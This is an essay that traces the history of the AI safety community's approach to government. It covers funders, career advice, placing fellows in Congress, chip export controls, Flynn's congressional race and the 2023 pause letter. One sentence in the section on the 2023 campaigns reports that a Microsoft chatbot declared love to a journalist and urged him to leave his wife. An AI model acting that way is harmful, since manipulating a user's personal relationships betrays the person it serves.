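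But Open Philanthropy did not always wait for experts to agree. It funded Fed Up, a campaign urging the Federal Reserve to keep interest rates low, while economists disagreed about whether this was wise. The best defence of treating AI policy differently is that a central bank can raise rates again within weeks, while an arms race or a bad AI law might last for years, though some AI rules would be easy to repeal.

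Personal background may also have mattered. Chloe Cockburn, who ran the criminal justice programme, came from the American Civil Liberties Union, which sues and lobbies governments. Muehlhauser had previously run MIRI. Each was probably better at spotting promising people in a field they knew, and someone from a lobbying organisation might have found more to fund in AI.

### What American charity law allows

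American tax law restricts lobbying by charities, but it allows more than people often assume. An ordinary charity can lobby as long as this is not a "substantial part" of what it does. Because that phrase is vague, Congress gave most charities the option of a numerical limit instead. A charity that chooses this option can spend the following on lobbying each year:

- 20% of the first $500,000 it spends on its charitable work
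- 15% of the next $500,000
- 10% of the next $500,000
- 5% of the rest, up to a total of $1 million for lobbying

No more than a quarter of the lobbying allowance can go towards urging the public to contact legislators. By Larks's figures, MIRI spent about $1.75 million in 2016. If all of that counted as charitable spending, MIRI could have spent up to $237,500 on lobbying, including about $59,000 on appeals to the public. The full amount would have paid for a small office in Washington but not a national campaign.

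Private foundations, such as Good Ventures, face stricter rules and pay a heavy tax on money they spend on lobbying or earmark for it. But a foundation can give general support to a charity that also lobbies, and it can fund a full and fair analysis of a bill, even one that reaches a firm conclusion. These limits cover attempts to influence legislation, so asking a regulator to change its rules usually doesn't count as lobbying.

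Charities and foundations cannot support candidates for office. Donors can fund unlimited lobbying through another kind of nonprofit, called a social welfare organisation, but they can't deduct the gift from their taxes. These rules may have discouraged a few of the small donors who read Larks. They don't explain Open Philanthropy's choices, because they also applied to its work on prisons and housing.

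### What 80,000 Hours told job-seekers

Around 2017, 80,000 Hours published *Guide to working in AI policy and strategy* by Miles Brundage, the FHI researcher who had commented on Flynn's essay. The guide described four kinds of work: research, jobs inside governments and companies, advocacy, and recruiting other people. Brundage thought research was probably more valuable than advocacy for the time being, because there were few good proposals to promote. But he thought advocacy might eventually be critical if a solution needed the support of many different groups.

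He warned that people could accidentally do more harm than good by encouraging an arms race or by discrediting the subject with sensational claims and poor analysis. He therefore advised them to be cautious and discuss their plans in detail with experts.

But he didn't tell them to avoid politics. He wrote that there was no substitute for working in or around governments or companies, because much of the useful knowledge isn't in books. Readers might learn who the important people were and which issues were off the table by interning in Congress, or by assisting a member of the British Parliament. He even recommended political campaigns as a way to practise speech writing and building coalitions. Readers were also supposed to get through about three AI papers a week and be ready to change jobs when power changed hands. (This is a demanding programme for someone who isn't yet supposed to ask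 for anything.)

Brundage distinguished present-day issues, such as driverless cars, from the effects of much more advanced AI. He estimated that less than 10% of AI policy work dealt with those effects, and he expected that research on them would be followed only years later by a time when implementing policies was especially critical. But he also gave a reason to start early: some questions are easier to settle before people's views and interests harden.

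In late 2021, 80,000 Hours was still advising people to spend their first few years learning about the issues and how government works, meeting people in the field and doing research, rather than pushing for a specific proposal. It cited the unilateralist's curse as one way people could accidentally make things worse. It also said research jobs were scarce. Until recently, newcomers had struggled to enter the field as researchers unless they could quickly become one of its top 30 or so people, while policy jobs could absorb hundreds. Anyone who followed this advice was therefore quite likely to end up working in or near government.

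Open Philanthropy helped pay for the advice, and three of the grants on Muehlhauser's list went to 80,000 Hours. The funder and the career advisers also consulted many of the same people. Brundage thanked Flynn, Dafoe and Beckstead, among others, for comments on his guide. A graduate who heard the same warning from a career adviser, a researcher and a possible employer might have taken it for three independent opinions.

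It is unclear how many people would otherwise have become advocates. Few organisations would have hired someone to lobby about AGI in 2017, so a graduate who ignored the guide might have founded such an organisation, joined a campaign against autonomous weapons or gone to work for Google. People who enjoy campaigning may never have consulted 80,000 Hours. The advice probably had most influence on readers who were already interested in policy but unsure how to begin. It gave them a good reason to delay making demands but no clear way to tell when to start.

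## Building expertise in government instead of lobbying

Many people who thought it too early to lobby still expected governments to make important decisions about AI one day. Before that happened, they wanted to get informed people into or close to government. Those people would learn how policy works, advise officials who asked for help, and earn enough trust to be consulted in a crisis. This work could start before anyone knew which AI policies were good.

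### Dafoe's theory of impact

Allan Dafoe, who then ran the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), set out the theory in *AI Governance: Opportunity and Theory of Impact* in September 2020. In his account, research first produces "assets", which somebody such as a chief executive, a general or a head of state later uses to make an important decision well. These assets include technical solutions, strategic insights, a shared understanding of the risks, and competent advisers with the authority and connections to be heard.

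Dafoe used the term "product model" for the common view that research is valuable for its written answers. That view suits vaccine research, where everybody knows what a finished product would look like, but he guessed that about 80% of the value of AI governance research came from other benefits. Someone who spends two years on a paper becomes an expert, meets other experts, gains some prestige and can train beginners. Dafoe still thought researchers should concentrate on writing good papers. Governments similarly award science grants on the merits of the research but justify the spending by the skilled people and new companies that result.

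How widely the field should spread its people depended on the kind of danger it expected. If one company's system might suddenly become far more intelligent than any human, it made sense to concentrate on the few companies that could build it. But AI might also spread gradually through the economy, as electricity did, and cause trouble through ordinary politics. For example, better sensors could expose a country's nuclear weapons to a first strike, and cheap surveillance could keep a dictator in power. Many officials would then make the important decisions, and they would need advisers who knew subjects like arms control and competition law. Dafoe wanted the field to be a "Metropolis" with close links to other experts, instead of an isolated island.

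Dafoe expected less from advance planning than Carrick Flynn, who had wanted research to untangle the big strategic questions before people acted. Dafoe predicted that any plan for the international control of AI written many years early was "almost guaranteed to fail", but he thought people would learn a lot by trying to write one. This makes the lack of agreement that Muehlhauser found in 2021 look less like failure, but it also makes failure hard to recognise. If most of the value lies in the expertise researchers gain, a donor can't learn much by reading their papers, and researchers who achieve nothing for ten years can always say that they are still preparing.

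Dafoe's main example was the attempt to control nuclear weapons after the Second World War. H. G. Wells had imagined atomic bombs in 1913 and helped Szilárd foresee the need for global control. But the negotiations of 1945 and 1946 depended on things Wells could not have known, including espionage, bargaining over Eastern Europe and the personalities involved. The most serious American plan, the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, needed the technical brilliance of people like Robert Oppenheimer. General Leslie Groves almost scuttled it, and then Bernard Baruch presented a distorted version badly. Dafoe concluded that experts must be ready to adapt what they know to the negotiation at hand, and need trusted access to whoever has power "in the room".

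The example is less encouraging than Dafoe made it sound, because good advisers can improve a government's proposal but can't make its rival agree to it. Oppenheimer and his colleagues had access, and the American government put forward a version of their plan, but the Soviet Union rejected it and tested its own bomb in 1949.

### The case for working in government

80,000 Hours had made a similar argument about the American government the year before. In *The case for building expertise to work on US AI policy*, Niel Bowerman (2019) wrote that the government would probably be a key actor in how people develop and use advanced AI. It could worsen or prevent a race between developers, and Bowerman thought it more likely to do well if more thoughtful, knowledgeable people worked in it. 80,000 Hours' announcement of the article warned that any one of these people might achieve very little.

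The 2023 revision, *Working in US AI policy*, explains how a junior recruit could gain influence. Elected politicians are generalists, so they rely on specialists to help them both choose their priorities and carry them out. Very few officials knew much about advanced AI, which gave a newcomer with that knowledge a chance to rise quickly. Someone who never got to work on an important AI decision would still have a useful career.

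80,000 Hours also roughly estimated how much influence officials have by dividing the discretionary federal budget, the part that Congress sets each year, by the number of people at different levels. This gave $142 million a year for each of the roughly 12,000 political appointees and top civil servants, compared with $700,000 for the average federal employee. (These figures fit a budget of $1.7 trillion, although the article gives $1.2 trillion.) It warned that this counts the same money several times, since an appointee and everyone below them can't all control it. In its very simple model of promotion, the average federal employee in Washington spends 6% of their career in the Senior Executive Service, the top grade of the civil service, although most would never reach it.

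In interviews, federal employees told 80,000 Hours that they were rarely responsible for anything remarkably good, and had more often helped by stopping policies that would have done unintended harm. An expert can do this without favouring a particular policy, which is useful in a field whose members can't agree on one. But 80,000 Hours couldn't check these stories, and people who have spent their careers in government have a reason to believe their work was worthwhile.

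An official's mistakes carry more weight than an outsider's. A later guide, 80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government*, lists a higher risk of accidental harm in government work than in most other AI governance careers. People who feared that lobbying might lead to a bad law should also have feared helping to write one from inside a ministry.

The strategy also depends on timing. In *The US AI policy landscape*, 80,000 Hours advised people to build expertise and connections before a "policy window" opens, because it may not stay open for long. Congress passed new meat safety laws four months after Upton Sinclair published *The Jungle*, a novel set in Chicago's meatpacking plants. It passed the Patriot Act, which included surveillance powers the Justice Department had wanted for years, about six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Having a proposal ready clearly helps whoever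 has one, and someone who arrives with expertise but no proposal may end up commenting on somebody else's.

### The think tanks and fellowships

The largest of these efforts was the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which opened at Georgetown University in January 2019. Its founding director, Jason Matheny, had previously run IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services. In 2021 Open Philanthropy added $42 million to the $55 million it had given CSET at the start. CSET studied questions that officials already wanted answered, such as where China gets its chips and who trains its engineers. Muehlhauser explained that Open Philanthropy was happy to fund work on such immediate questions, even by people with no interest in transformative AI, if the work had a decent chance of making transformative AI go better.

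The Wilson Center's seminars took less of an official's time. Congressional staff, people from the executive branch and a few members of Congress attended them to learn about AI. GovAI focused on research and on training new researchers.

Open Philanthropy then began to pay for people to work in government offices. Its Technology Policy Fellowship trained recruits and helped them find full-time positions in congressional offices, executive agencies or think tanks, initially for six or twelve months. A 1970 law allows nonprofits to pay such fellows' salaries while they work for the government. The 2022 group, which worked on AI or biosecurity, cost $2,869,940, according to Good Ventures' record of the grant. Remco Zwetsloot, who had worked at CSET, co-founded the Horizon Institute for Public Service that year, and Horizon took over the programme.

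Horizon grew quickly. Good Ventures gave it $11.8 million in 2023, as the Washington Examiner reported in *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. In its own review of 2025, quoted in Longterm Wiki's entry on Horizon, the institute said its programmes had helped more than 150 people move into technology policy in three years. Its fellowship had over a hundred current and former fellows by July 2026, when Binghamton University advertised the 2027 places to its students. Fellows can now stay for up to two years.

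The charity evaluator Founders Pledge reported that every fellow who had finished Horizon's programme had stayed in policy or public service. This is good evidence that Horizon starts careers, though people who apply for a policy fellowship probably already want that kind of career. It doesn't show whether the fellows have made AI safer, and nobody seems to have measured that.

The field also had trouble producing senior people. Brundage (2024), who by then worked at OpenAI, had the impression that there were too many junior AI policy researchers for the available jobs and too few who could work independently and supervise others. He thought experience took time to gain. Funding more fellowships could quickly add junior researchers, but it couldn't speed up that process. New government jobs for senior experts made the shortage worse, because the people best suited to them were often supervising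 beginners somewhere else.

### Chip research and the export controls

The October 2022 controls on chip sales to China also covered the machines that make advanced chips. These controls are probably the best candidate for a major policy that the strategy influenced.

CSET's Saif Khan had studied the semiconductor supply chain in detail, and in 2020 Muehlhauser listed Khan's work among the research he had found helpful. A handful of companies in the United States, Japan and the Netherlands made the equipment that the most advanced chip factories needed. In a paper for the Brookings Institution that year, Khan and Carrick Flynn argued that a few democracies could keep China dependent on them for the best chips by refusing to sell it this equipment. Flynn, who had also moved to CSET, had mostly opposed proposing concrete policies three years earlier.

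Several people from CSET then joined the White House. Tarun Chhabra became the senior director for technology and national security in January 2021, Matheny took a senior post there soon afterwards, and Khan later worked for the National Security Council. The controls followed much of the logic of their research. In early 2023 Japan and the Netherlands agreed to add their own restrictions.

The same people wrote about chips, went into government and worked there while it adopted a similar policy. We can still only infer that the controls would have been different without them. The first Trump administration had pressed the Dutch government to stop ASML from selling its most advanced chipmaking machines to China, and had cut off much of the Chinese company Huawei's chip supply. Schmidt's commission had also recommended controls on chipmaking equipment, so some restrictions were likely whoever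 was in the White House. The CSET group more plausibly affected which machines the controls covered and how soon America asked its allies to join in.

It is also unclear whether the influence was good for safety. The controls may have slowed Chinese AI and given the United States more time to be careful, but they also made the rivalry worse and gave China a strong reason to build its own chip industry. Working in the White House doesn't remove the uncertainty about whether a policy will do good or harm.

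Horizon fellows later worked on export controls too. The Washington Examiner found in Horizon's own profiles that one fellow had supported export controls at the House Foreign Affairs Committee and another had studied them at the Commerce Department bureau that enforces them. Both received offers to stay on in government. The newspaper also noted that Senator Jim Banks, who had hosted a fellow, introduced a bill in August 2025 to give American customers priority over foreign ones for the best chips. His office didn't answer when asked whether the fellow had helped with the bill. The profiles are direct evidence of what the two fellows worked on, but the Banks case only suggests that a fellow may have contributed to the bill.

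### The 2023 executive order and the safety institutes

On 30 October 2023, Biden signed an executive order on AI that required companies to tell the government about their largest training runs and the results of their safety tests. Ben Buchanan, the White House's special adviser on AI, helped lead work on the order. He had previously led CSET's work on AI and cybersecurity.

Matheny, who had left the White House to run the RAND Corporation, told an internal meeting that month that RAND's analyses had fed into new export controls and into an important White House action due within days. This is fairly direct evidence, though Matheny was not a neutral source, since he was telling his own staff that their work mattered. RAND was also only one of many influences. Biden's deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, told the Associated Press that the president had become more worried about AI after watching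 a *Mission: Impossible* film whose villain is a rogue AI.

People from the safety community also took senior jobs in the first government AI safety institutes. Paul Christiano became head of AI safety at the American institute in April 2024, and Jade Leung, a former head of research at GovAI, became chief technology officer of the British one. These jobs gave them a lot of say over what the institutes tested and how. But both had also worked at OpenAI, so their careers are better evidence for Dafoe's view that research can produce experts whom governments will later want than for the value of fellowships and seminars.

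It's harder to say whether the community was responsible for the institutes' existence. The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in May 2023 and wanted his country to lead on AI safety. He might have founded an institute without any of the people from Oxford, but he would have had much more trouble staffing it.

### Politico's investigation

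In October 2023 Brendan Bordelon's Politico investigation, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows through Horizon. Majority Leader Chuck Schumer's three main allies on AI legislation, Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. So did Senator Richard Blumenthal, who wanted to require licenses for developing advanced AI. His fellow had come straight from OpenAI.

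Bordelon quoted critics of the network. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, thought its interest in extinction would distract Congress from harms AI was already causing, such as bias and loss of privacy. She also expected licences to protect the companies that could afford them, including OpenAI and Anthropic, which had close links to Open Philanthropy. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, Muehlhauser sat on its board, and Karnofsky was married to its president. Tim Stretton, of the Project On Government Oversight, said fellows had a conflict of interest when they worked on laws that might benefit their backers.

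Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, replied that neither the funder nor its grantees were after money, and that rules for the most powerful models would burden rich companies and spare small ones. Moskovitz promised to give any profit from Anthropic to charity. Zwetsloot said Horizon did not pursue particular policies, choose fellows for their beliefs about long-term risks or direct them to particular offices. The senators' offices that replied said either that the senators made their own decisions or that the fellow had little to do with AI policy.

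The replies deal reasonably well with the suspicion that the programme was a way to enrich AI companies, but they are less convincing on neutrality. In August 2022 an Open Philanthropy document said that the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, although it also welcomed a variety of views and didn't expect a particular worldview. A funder with no financial interest can still want particular laws, and citizens may reasonably want to know that it is paying someone who helps draft them.

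Former congressman David Skaggs made this point by asking readers to imagine that the pro-Israel lobby AIPAC had used a separate foundation to pay for foreign policy experts in congressional offices. Federally registered lobbyists must report every quarter who pays them and which issues they work on. Horizon fellows don't have to file such reports, so in this respect quietly placing experts in offices is less accountable than lobbying.

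But outsiders could trace the network. Open Philanthropy published its grants, Horizon named its fellows on its website, and Bordelon used both. Fortune (2023) described the influence as covert, which seems too strong. Outsiders couldn't see the work itself, such as which paragraph of a bill a fellow had written, but most congressional staff work is hidden in the same way. Other groups fund fellows too. TechCongress reported in *Where They're Serving* that it placed 15 technologists from its sixteenth group in congressional offices and committees in 2026. Disclosing who funds each fellow and which subjects the fellow works on would answer much of the complaint without ending the fellowships.

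The strongest evidence of quiet advocacy is an email that Jeff Alstott, a scientist at the think tank RAND, sent in April 2023 to members of the Omidyar Network, another donor's group of policy organisations. It contained a detailed proposal for licensing advanced AI. Alstott wrote that he had shared the proposal with about 40 congressional staff from both parties, and asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND said that the document wasn't final and that funders had no influence over its recommendations. But giving congressional staff a proposal for a law is still policy advocacy. An open campaign would at least have let opponents like Raji read the proposal and respond.

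By 2023, some of the people Open Philanthropy had paid to understand AI policy were recommending laws. The article described this real change, but the headline's claim that the network had taken over Washington was an exaggeration, since Congress did not pass the licensing plan.

### After the change of administration

Contacts in one administration are of limited use in the next. Political appointees such as Buchanan and Chhabra left when Biden did, and within days Trump revoked the order they had worked on. The safety institute survived under a new name, but in March 2025 Trump ordered the Wilson Center to shrink to the minimum the law required, and within weeks most of its staff were on leave.

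Jess Whittlestone, in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, accepted that political interest would rise and fall, as it had between Britain's safety summit in 2023 and the Paris summit in early 2025. The strategy had started with experts who had no proposals, but Whittlestone, who advises the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, suggested also writing rules that could not pass at the time, so that they would be ready if an accident changed politicians' minds. In the meantime, experts could work on things that governments wanted for other reasons, such as preparing for AI-assisted cyberattacks.

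Horizon protected itself somewhat by working with both parties. The Washington Examiner counted nine Horizon fellows placed in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. The conservative Heritage Foundation had also taken Horizon fellows.

By September 2026, though, experts who had worked for an organisation linked to effective altruism could lose a Republican office's trust, even if they had never asked for a law. Scribner (2026) reported in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* that the Defense Department had posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", and that Trump's adviser David Sacks had described groups linked to the movement as part of a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Nolan and Forlini (2026), in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, reported fears that such attacks could break up an emerging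 bipartisan agreement on AI rules.

The organisations have carried on. GovAI ran a summer fellowship in Washington from June to August 2026 and has advertised for a head of US policy. The Federation of American Scientists introduced its own AI policy fellows in October 2026. Dafoe now directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind. His theory allows for this, since the decision-maker may be a company, but a government can't rely on experts who go to work for the companies it may have to regulate.

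Congress still has few experts. *Rep. Nathaniel Moran is hiring a dedicated AI staffer* (Irwin, 2026) reports that apparently no member of the House directly employed anyone who worked only on AI. Most technical knowledge comes from committee staff, and the majority party hires most of them, so a change in control of the House can change who gives advice.

Demand for AI expertise is growing in both parties, however. In November 2026, 26 House members, seven of them Republicans, founded a caucus on AI safety and innovation that plans to seek out independent experts (Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*). One of its leaders, the Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran, is recruiting an AI specialist directly for his office. Three years earlier, Zwetsloot had told Politico that he hoped government offices would one day have enough experts of their own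 to make programmes like Horizon unnecessary.

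## How the community turned towards advocacy, 2020 to 2023

While CSET and Horizon were placing experts in government, a few effective altruists started to lobby openly and pay for election campaigns. They began with pandemics, because COVID-19 had made the danger obvious and they already knew what they wanted Congress to do about it.

### Guarding Against Pandemics

Gabe Bankman-Fried founded the lobbying group Guarding Against Pandemics while he was a junior congressional aide, according to InfluenceWatch's *Gabe Bankman-Fried*. His brother Sam, an effective altruist who had made a fortune from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, funded it. The group wanted Congress to put $30 billion for pandemic preparedness into a spending bill that Democrats were writing in 2021. It ran advertisements in the home states of Joe Manchin and Kyrsten Sinema, two Democratic senators whose votes the bill needed.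 In 2022 it hired 26 lobbyists and spent over $1 million on lobbying.

In a 2021 appeal to donors, *Guarding Against Pandemics*, the group pointed out that people who took catastrophic pandemics seriously had mostly not tried lobbying or political donations. Its case was much easier to make than an AI lobbyist's would have been. Hardly anybody thought that faster vaccines would make the next pandemic worse, so Muehlhauser's uncertainty about whether intervening would help or harm barely arose.

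Readers still had doubts. Larks, who reviewed AI charities, asked why a non-partisan group was collecting money through ActBlue, which as far as he knew served only Democrats. Another reader asked how the group would avoid making effective altruism a partisan cause. Somebody who worked with the group replied that it was also looking for Republican allies, but that a small lobby has to concentrate on the party in power because that party writes the bills.

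The campaign for $30 billion had "basically failed" by the following spring, according to a Puck article quoted on Election Law Blog. The Biden administration's original proposal had included the money, but little or none of it survived the negotiations in Congress, and then Manchin blocked the whole bill. A former Biden official later told an effective altruist that the White House couldn't fight hard for the money because voters weren't asking for it. If that is right, the lobbyists lacked public demand that a broader campaign might have created.

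The brothers also tried to elect people who cared about pandemics. Sam Bankman-Fried made his first political donations in 2020, totaling $5.6 million according to InfluenceWatch. For the 2022 elections, he was the main donor to Protect Our Future, a super PAC, or committee that can spend unlimited sums on advertising if it doesn't coordinate with the candidate. The Washington Times (2022) put its size at $28 million. Gabe's group vetted candidates from both parties, and Protect Our Future then campaigned for some of the Democrats, according to NBC News' *Brothers behind Democrats' 'crypto PAC' say they're actually pandemic-focused*. Sam had also given $2 million to a committee that backed crypto-friendly candidates, so voters had some reason to question his motives.

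### Flynn's campaign for Congress

Protect Our Future backed Carrick Flynn more heavily than any other candidate. In 2017, Flynn had thought the field was not ready to propose AI policies. In February 2022 he entered the Democratic primary for a new House seat in Oregon, where he had grown up and which he had moved back to in 2020. He campaigned mainly on preventing pandemics, not on AI.

The super PAC, Protect Our Future, spent $11.4 million on Carrick Flynn's race, a record for one committee backing one candidate in a House primary, according to Willamette Week's *Three Political Action Committees Supporting Democratic Candidate Carrick Flynn* (2022). Willamette Week's *Crypto-Backed Oregon Congressional Candidate Loses to Andrea Salinas* (2022) reported that this included more than $800,000 for attacks on Salinas, his main rival, in the final days. A second committee, set up to support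 Asian Americans in politics, spent $846,000 on Flynn, who is white. Its money also came from Protect Our Future, but reporting rules let it withhold the source until after the vote. Michigan Public (2022) reported that another rival, Cody Reynolds, told NPR, "If Carrick Flynn wins this race, democracy is dead."

Flynn came second of nine candidates on 17 May, with about 19% of the vote to Salinas's 38%. Willamette Week's *A Crypto Billionaire’s Campaign Spending Achieved Little in Oregon* (2022) reported that he and his backers had spent about $14 million, or more than $1,200 per vote, compared with about $100 per vote for Salinas and her backers. In the newspaper's view, Flynn had hardly campaigned in the ordinary sense. He never tried to meet the mayor of Salem, the district's largest city, and he annoyed environmentalists by attacking efforts to protect the northern spotted owl. Most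 voters knew him only from television advertisements.

The next day Daniel Eth, who had donated the legal maximum to Flynn's campaign, published *Some potential lessons from Carrick’s Congressional bid*. Eth thought future candidates should hold local office first, build recent ties to the district and vote in every election (Flynn had reportedly voted in 2 of the previous 30). The press had attacked Flynn's link to cryptocurrency, but Eth was encouraged that it had mostly left effective altruism alone, even though Flynn was a vegan who had written about superintelligence with Nick Bostrom. Eth guessed that over 30% of American effective altruists would have at least a 20% chance of reaching Congress if they devoted themselves to it.

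Flynn's two-to-one defeat despite record spending makes that guess hard to believe, though it concerned people who would prepare for years, and Flynn had not. A local Democratic organiser replied that effective altruists didn't understand how the campaign had looked in Oregon. Voters kept asking what Flynn had actually done, and his website's claim that he had directed a billion dollars to health programmes only confused them. The organiser counted fewer than 10 donations from Oregonians outside Flynn's family, against more than 750 for Salinas. The organiser also thought the attack advertisements had made government look corrupt, which was a poor result for funders who wanted government to prevent pandemics.

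The campaign also revived the old worry that politics makes people reason badly. Eth noticed supporters citing a betting market's roughly even odds for Flynn and Salinas as proof that the race would be close, when those odds could equally mean that nobody knew who would win. A commenter on *The best $5,800 I’ve ever donated to pandemic prevention*, an appeal for Flynn, was fairly confident that such posts lowered the quality of discussion. Eth advised people writing about the race to get feedback from other effective altruists first, partly because outsiders might be reading. Such caution is normal in politics, but it made frank argument harder in a community that valued it. In July, another member argued in *EA shouldn’t try to exercise direct political power* that the movement should give up such attempts.

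FTX went bankrupt that November. A jury later convicted Sam Bankman-Fried of fraud, and prosecutors said more than $100 million of customers' money went to political donations. FTX's new managers asked recipients to return political contributions, but Flynn told Willamette Week (*Bankrupt Crypto Firm FTX Wants Political Contributions Back*, 2023) that his campaign had nothing to return, because the super PAC had spent its money independently. Guarding Against Pandemics lost its main funder, and the scandal gave opponents of any later campaign an easy way to discredit it.

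It did much less to stop campaigns about AI, because those had other donors. In 2021, for example, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, had given the Future of Life Institute cryptocurrency worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

### The argument over slowing AI down

Few people had yet applied the new boldness about pandemics to AI, but some of those most worried about AI were losing hope in technical research. In *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, from November 2021, Yudkowsky called the situation "incredibly grim" and did not see how hard work alone could fix it. In early April 2022 he announced, in a post that was nominally an April Fools' joke, that MIRI would now help humanity to die "with dignity".

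A few days later a LessWrong user called lc published "What an actually pessimistic containment strategy looks like", which compared AGI to an Iranian nuclear bomb. Israel builds missile defences, but it also uses sanctions and sabotage and tries to persuade Iranian scientists to defect, because every day without an Iranian bomb is a gain. People who expected AGI to kill everyone, and doubted that alignment research would succeed, had at least as much reason to want a delay. Yet lc had learned informally that trying to get AGI researchers to stop was "quasi-taboo".

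lc wanted an organisation that would talk to these researchers, and had tried it once. EleutherAI, a volunteer group that released large language models for anyone to use, had an online chat room where members discussed the dangers of AGI. lc went there and argued politely for about an hour that the group's publications were bringing those dangers closer. Some members admitted that they liked publishing exciting work whether or not it was dangerous, and the group later did more alignment research. lc didn't know whether the conversation had caused this, and EleutherAI's members already cared about alignment, so they were easier to persuade than most researchers at DeepMind would have been.

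Many readers evidently wanted this discussion. The post is listed with 687 points and 138 comments on LessWrong's *Slowing Down AI*, an index of writing on the subject. Some readers denied that there was a taboo, and lc conceded that the word was too strong. One reader had discussed the idea with others for five years but had argued against it, comparing AI to climate change and asking how much harder it would be to limit fossil fuels if the only acknowledged experts on their effects were oil engineers. The reader had thought it better to win over the engineers first, but had since changed sides, partly because AGI now seemed likely around 2030 rather than 2040, which left less time for persuasion.

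Another commenter suggested that governance researchers avoided protest because officials might stop trusting them and so not consult them in a crisis. This is a decent reason for some people to avoid protests, but it doesn't apply to people whom officials wouldn't have consulted anyway.

In December 2022, three weeks after ChatGPT came out, Grace took up lc's complaint in the essay whose arguments about arms races and AI researchers appear above. She agreed that there seemed to be a quasi-taboo. She defined slowing down broadly, to include cutting funds for AI in general, moving researchers to less risky projects, and halting one kind of work until people were confident that it was safe.

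Some of the reasons she listed for dismissing all this had nothing to do with governments. Some people believed that faster progress was safer because it would come in smoother steps, or that safety research was best done on systems close to the dangerous ones. Others hoped that AGI would let them live for a very long time, and a delay might mean dying just before it arrived. Some found it fascinating to work out how minds function. People also associated the phrase "slow down AGI" with terrorism, though it could mean asking companies to agree on when to pause.

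Grace argued that coordination didn't have to be what people pictured, a miraculous treaty that every country would be tempted to break. Nearly everyone avoids eating sand without a treaty, because they don't want to eat it. People also avoid wearing Victorian clothes, which many of them find beautiful, because it would be strange. If AGI really would kill its makers, she argued, spreading good information might be enough to stop most people from building it. This works only for people who accept the premise. A company that puts the risk at 5% and the profits at a trillion dollars may still want to build it.

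She also doubted that ordinary people were hard to convince, because she had never had trouble discussing AI risk with strangers. A make-up artist at Sephora ranted to her about it, and a driver in Santiago agreed excitedly. These are only anecdotes, but polls soon showed similar concern among the public. In August 2023, the Pew Research Center found that 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 38% in December 2022.

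Grace mainly accused the community of a double standard. It put enormous effort into alignment despite the difficulty, but treated the difficulty of coordination as a reason to give up. She compared this to a friend who says they want to go to the beach, then mentions the wind, a package that might arrive and a jacket that needs washing. She wrote that if people had approached technical safety in that spirit, Yudkowsky would have noticed the obstacles in 2005 and given up.

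The charge of a double standard seems fair when applied to people who rejected slowing AI without thinking about it, and Grace herself only tentatively favoured slowing AI and mainly wanted people to consider it. But a difference between alignment research and political work explains part of the double standard. A few mathematicians can attempt alignment without anybody's permission, and if they fail they have mostly wasted their own time, whereas a failed political campaign can leave behind a bad law or new enemies. That is a reason to be more careful with politics, but not to assume that it is hopeless.

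### The public campaigns of 2023

By early 2023 perhaps 100 million people were using ChatGPT. In February a Microsoft chatbot built on an OpenAI model declared its love for a New York Times columnist and urged him to leave his wife. In March OpenAI released GPT-4, a much stronger model. People who had never read a philosophy paper could now see that AI was improving quickly and that its makers didn't fully control it.

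Later that month, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter in which it asked every laboratory to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Elon Musk also signed, although he had just founded his own AI company. No leading company announced a pause, but newspapers and politicians around the world discussed the idea.

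Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought the letter's demands were too weak. In an article for *Time* on 29 March, he called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. He wrote that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by air strike. A reporter raised the article at a White House press briefing the next day, and much of the online argument was about the air strikes. Yudkowsky was asking for something very close to the unanimous global action he had called impossible in 2008. He still didn't expect it to happen, but he no longer saw that as a reason not to call for it.

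The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a much shorter statement on 30 May. Its one sentence said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Bengio and Hinton had shared computing's highest prize, the Turing Award, with Yann LeCun, who didn't sign. So a public warning had not turned the whole profession against safety, which some people had feared it would. But the statement didn't call for any particular policy, so a company could sign it and carry on as before.

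Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan criticised the statement the next day in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023). According to MINT Lab's summary, *Response to Statement on Existential Risk*, they thought the danger came from the people in a position to control AI, not from AI directly. They wanted institutions that would deal with existing harms and prepare for new ones, and more influence for groups that had warned about such harms for years. They also asked whether a democratic majority anywhere supported building such powerful systems at all. That question is more radical than anything in the statement, and someone who took it seriously might well support a pause.

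MIRI changed more than any other organisation. During 2023 it moved its main effort from alignment research to communications and policy, and Malo Bourgon, its new chief executive, spoke at one of Chuck Schumer's Senate forums on AI that December. In its strategy update the following month, MIRI ranked policy and communications ahead of research. It now thought alignment research was extremely unlikely to succeed in time, and wanted governments to agree internationally to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans.

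### Barnett's argument

By the autumn of 2023, governments were doing more than many people in AI safety had expected. On 1 November, two days after Biden signed his executive order and on the first day of Britain's AI summit, the AI forecaster Matthew Barnett argued in *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk* (2023) that the community had been wrong about how society would respond. Many stories of AI catastrophe, he wrote, assume that people won't see the danger until too late, or will do little about it. He thought that this was now clearly false, and that society would give AI something close to the attention it deserved.

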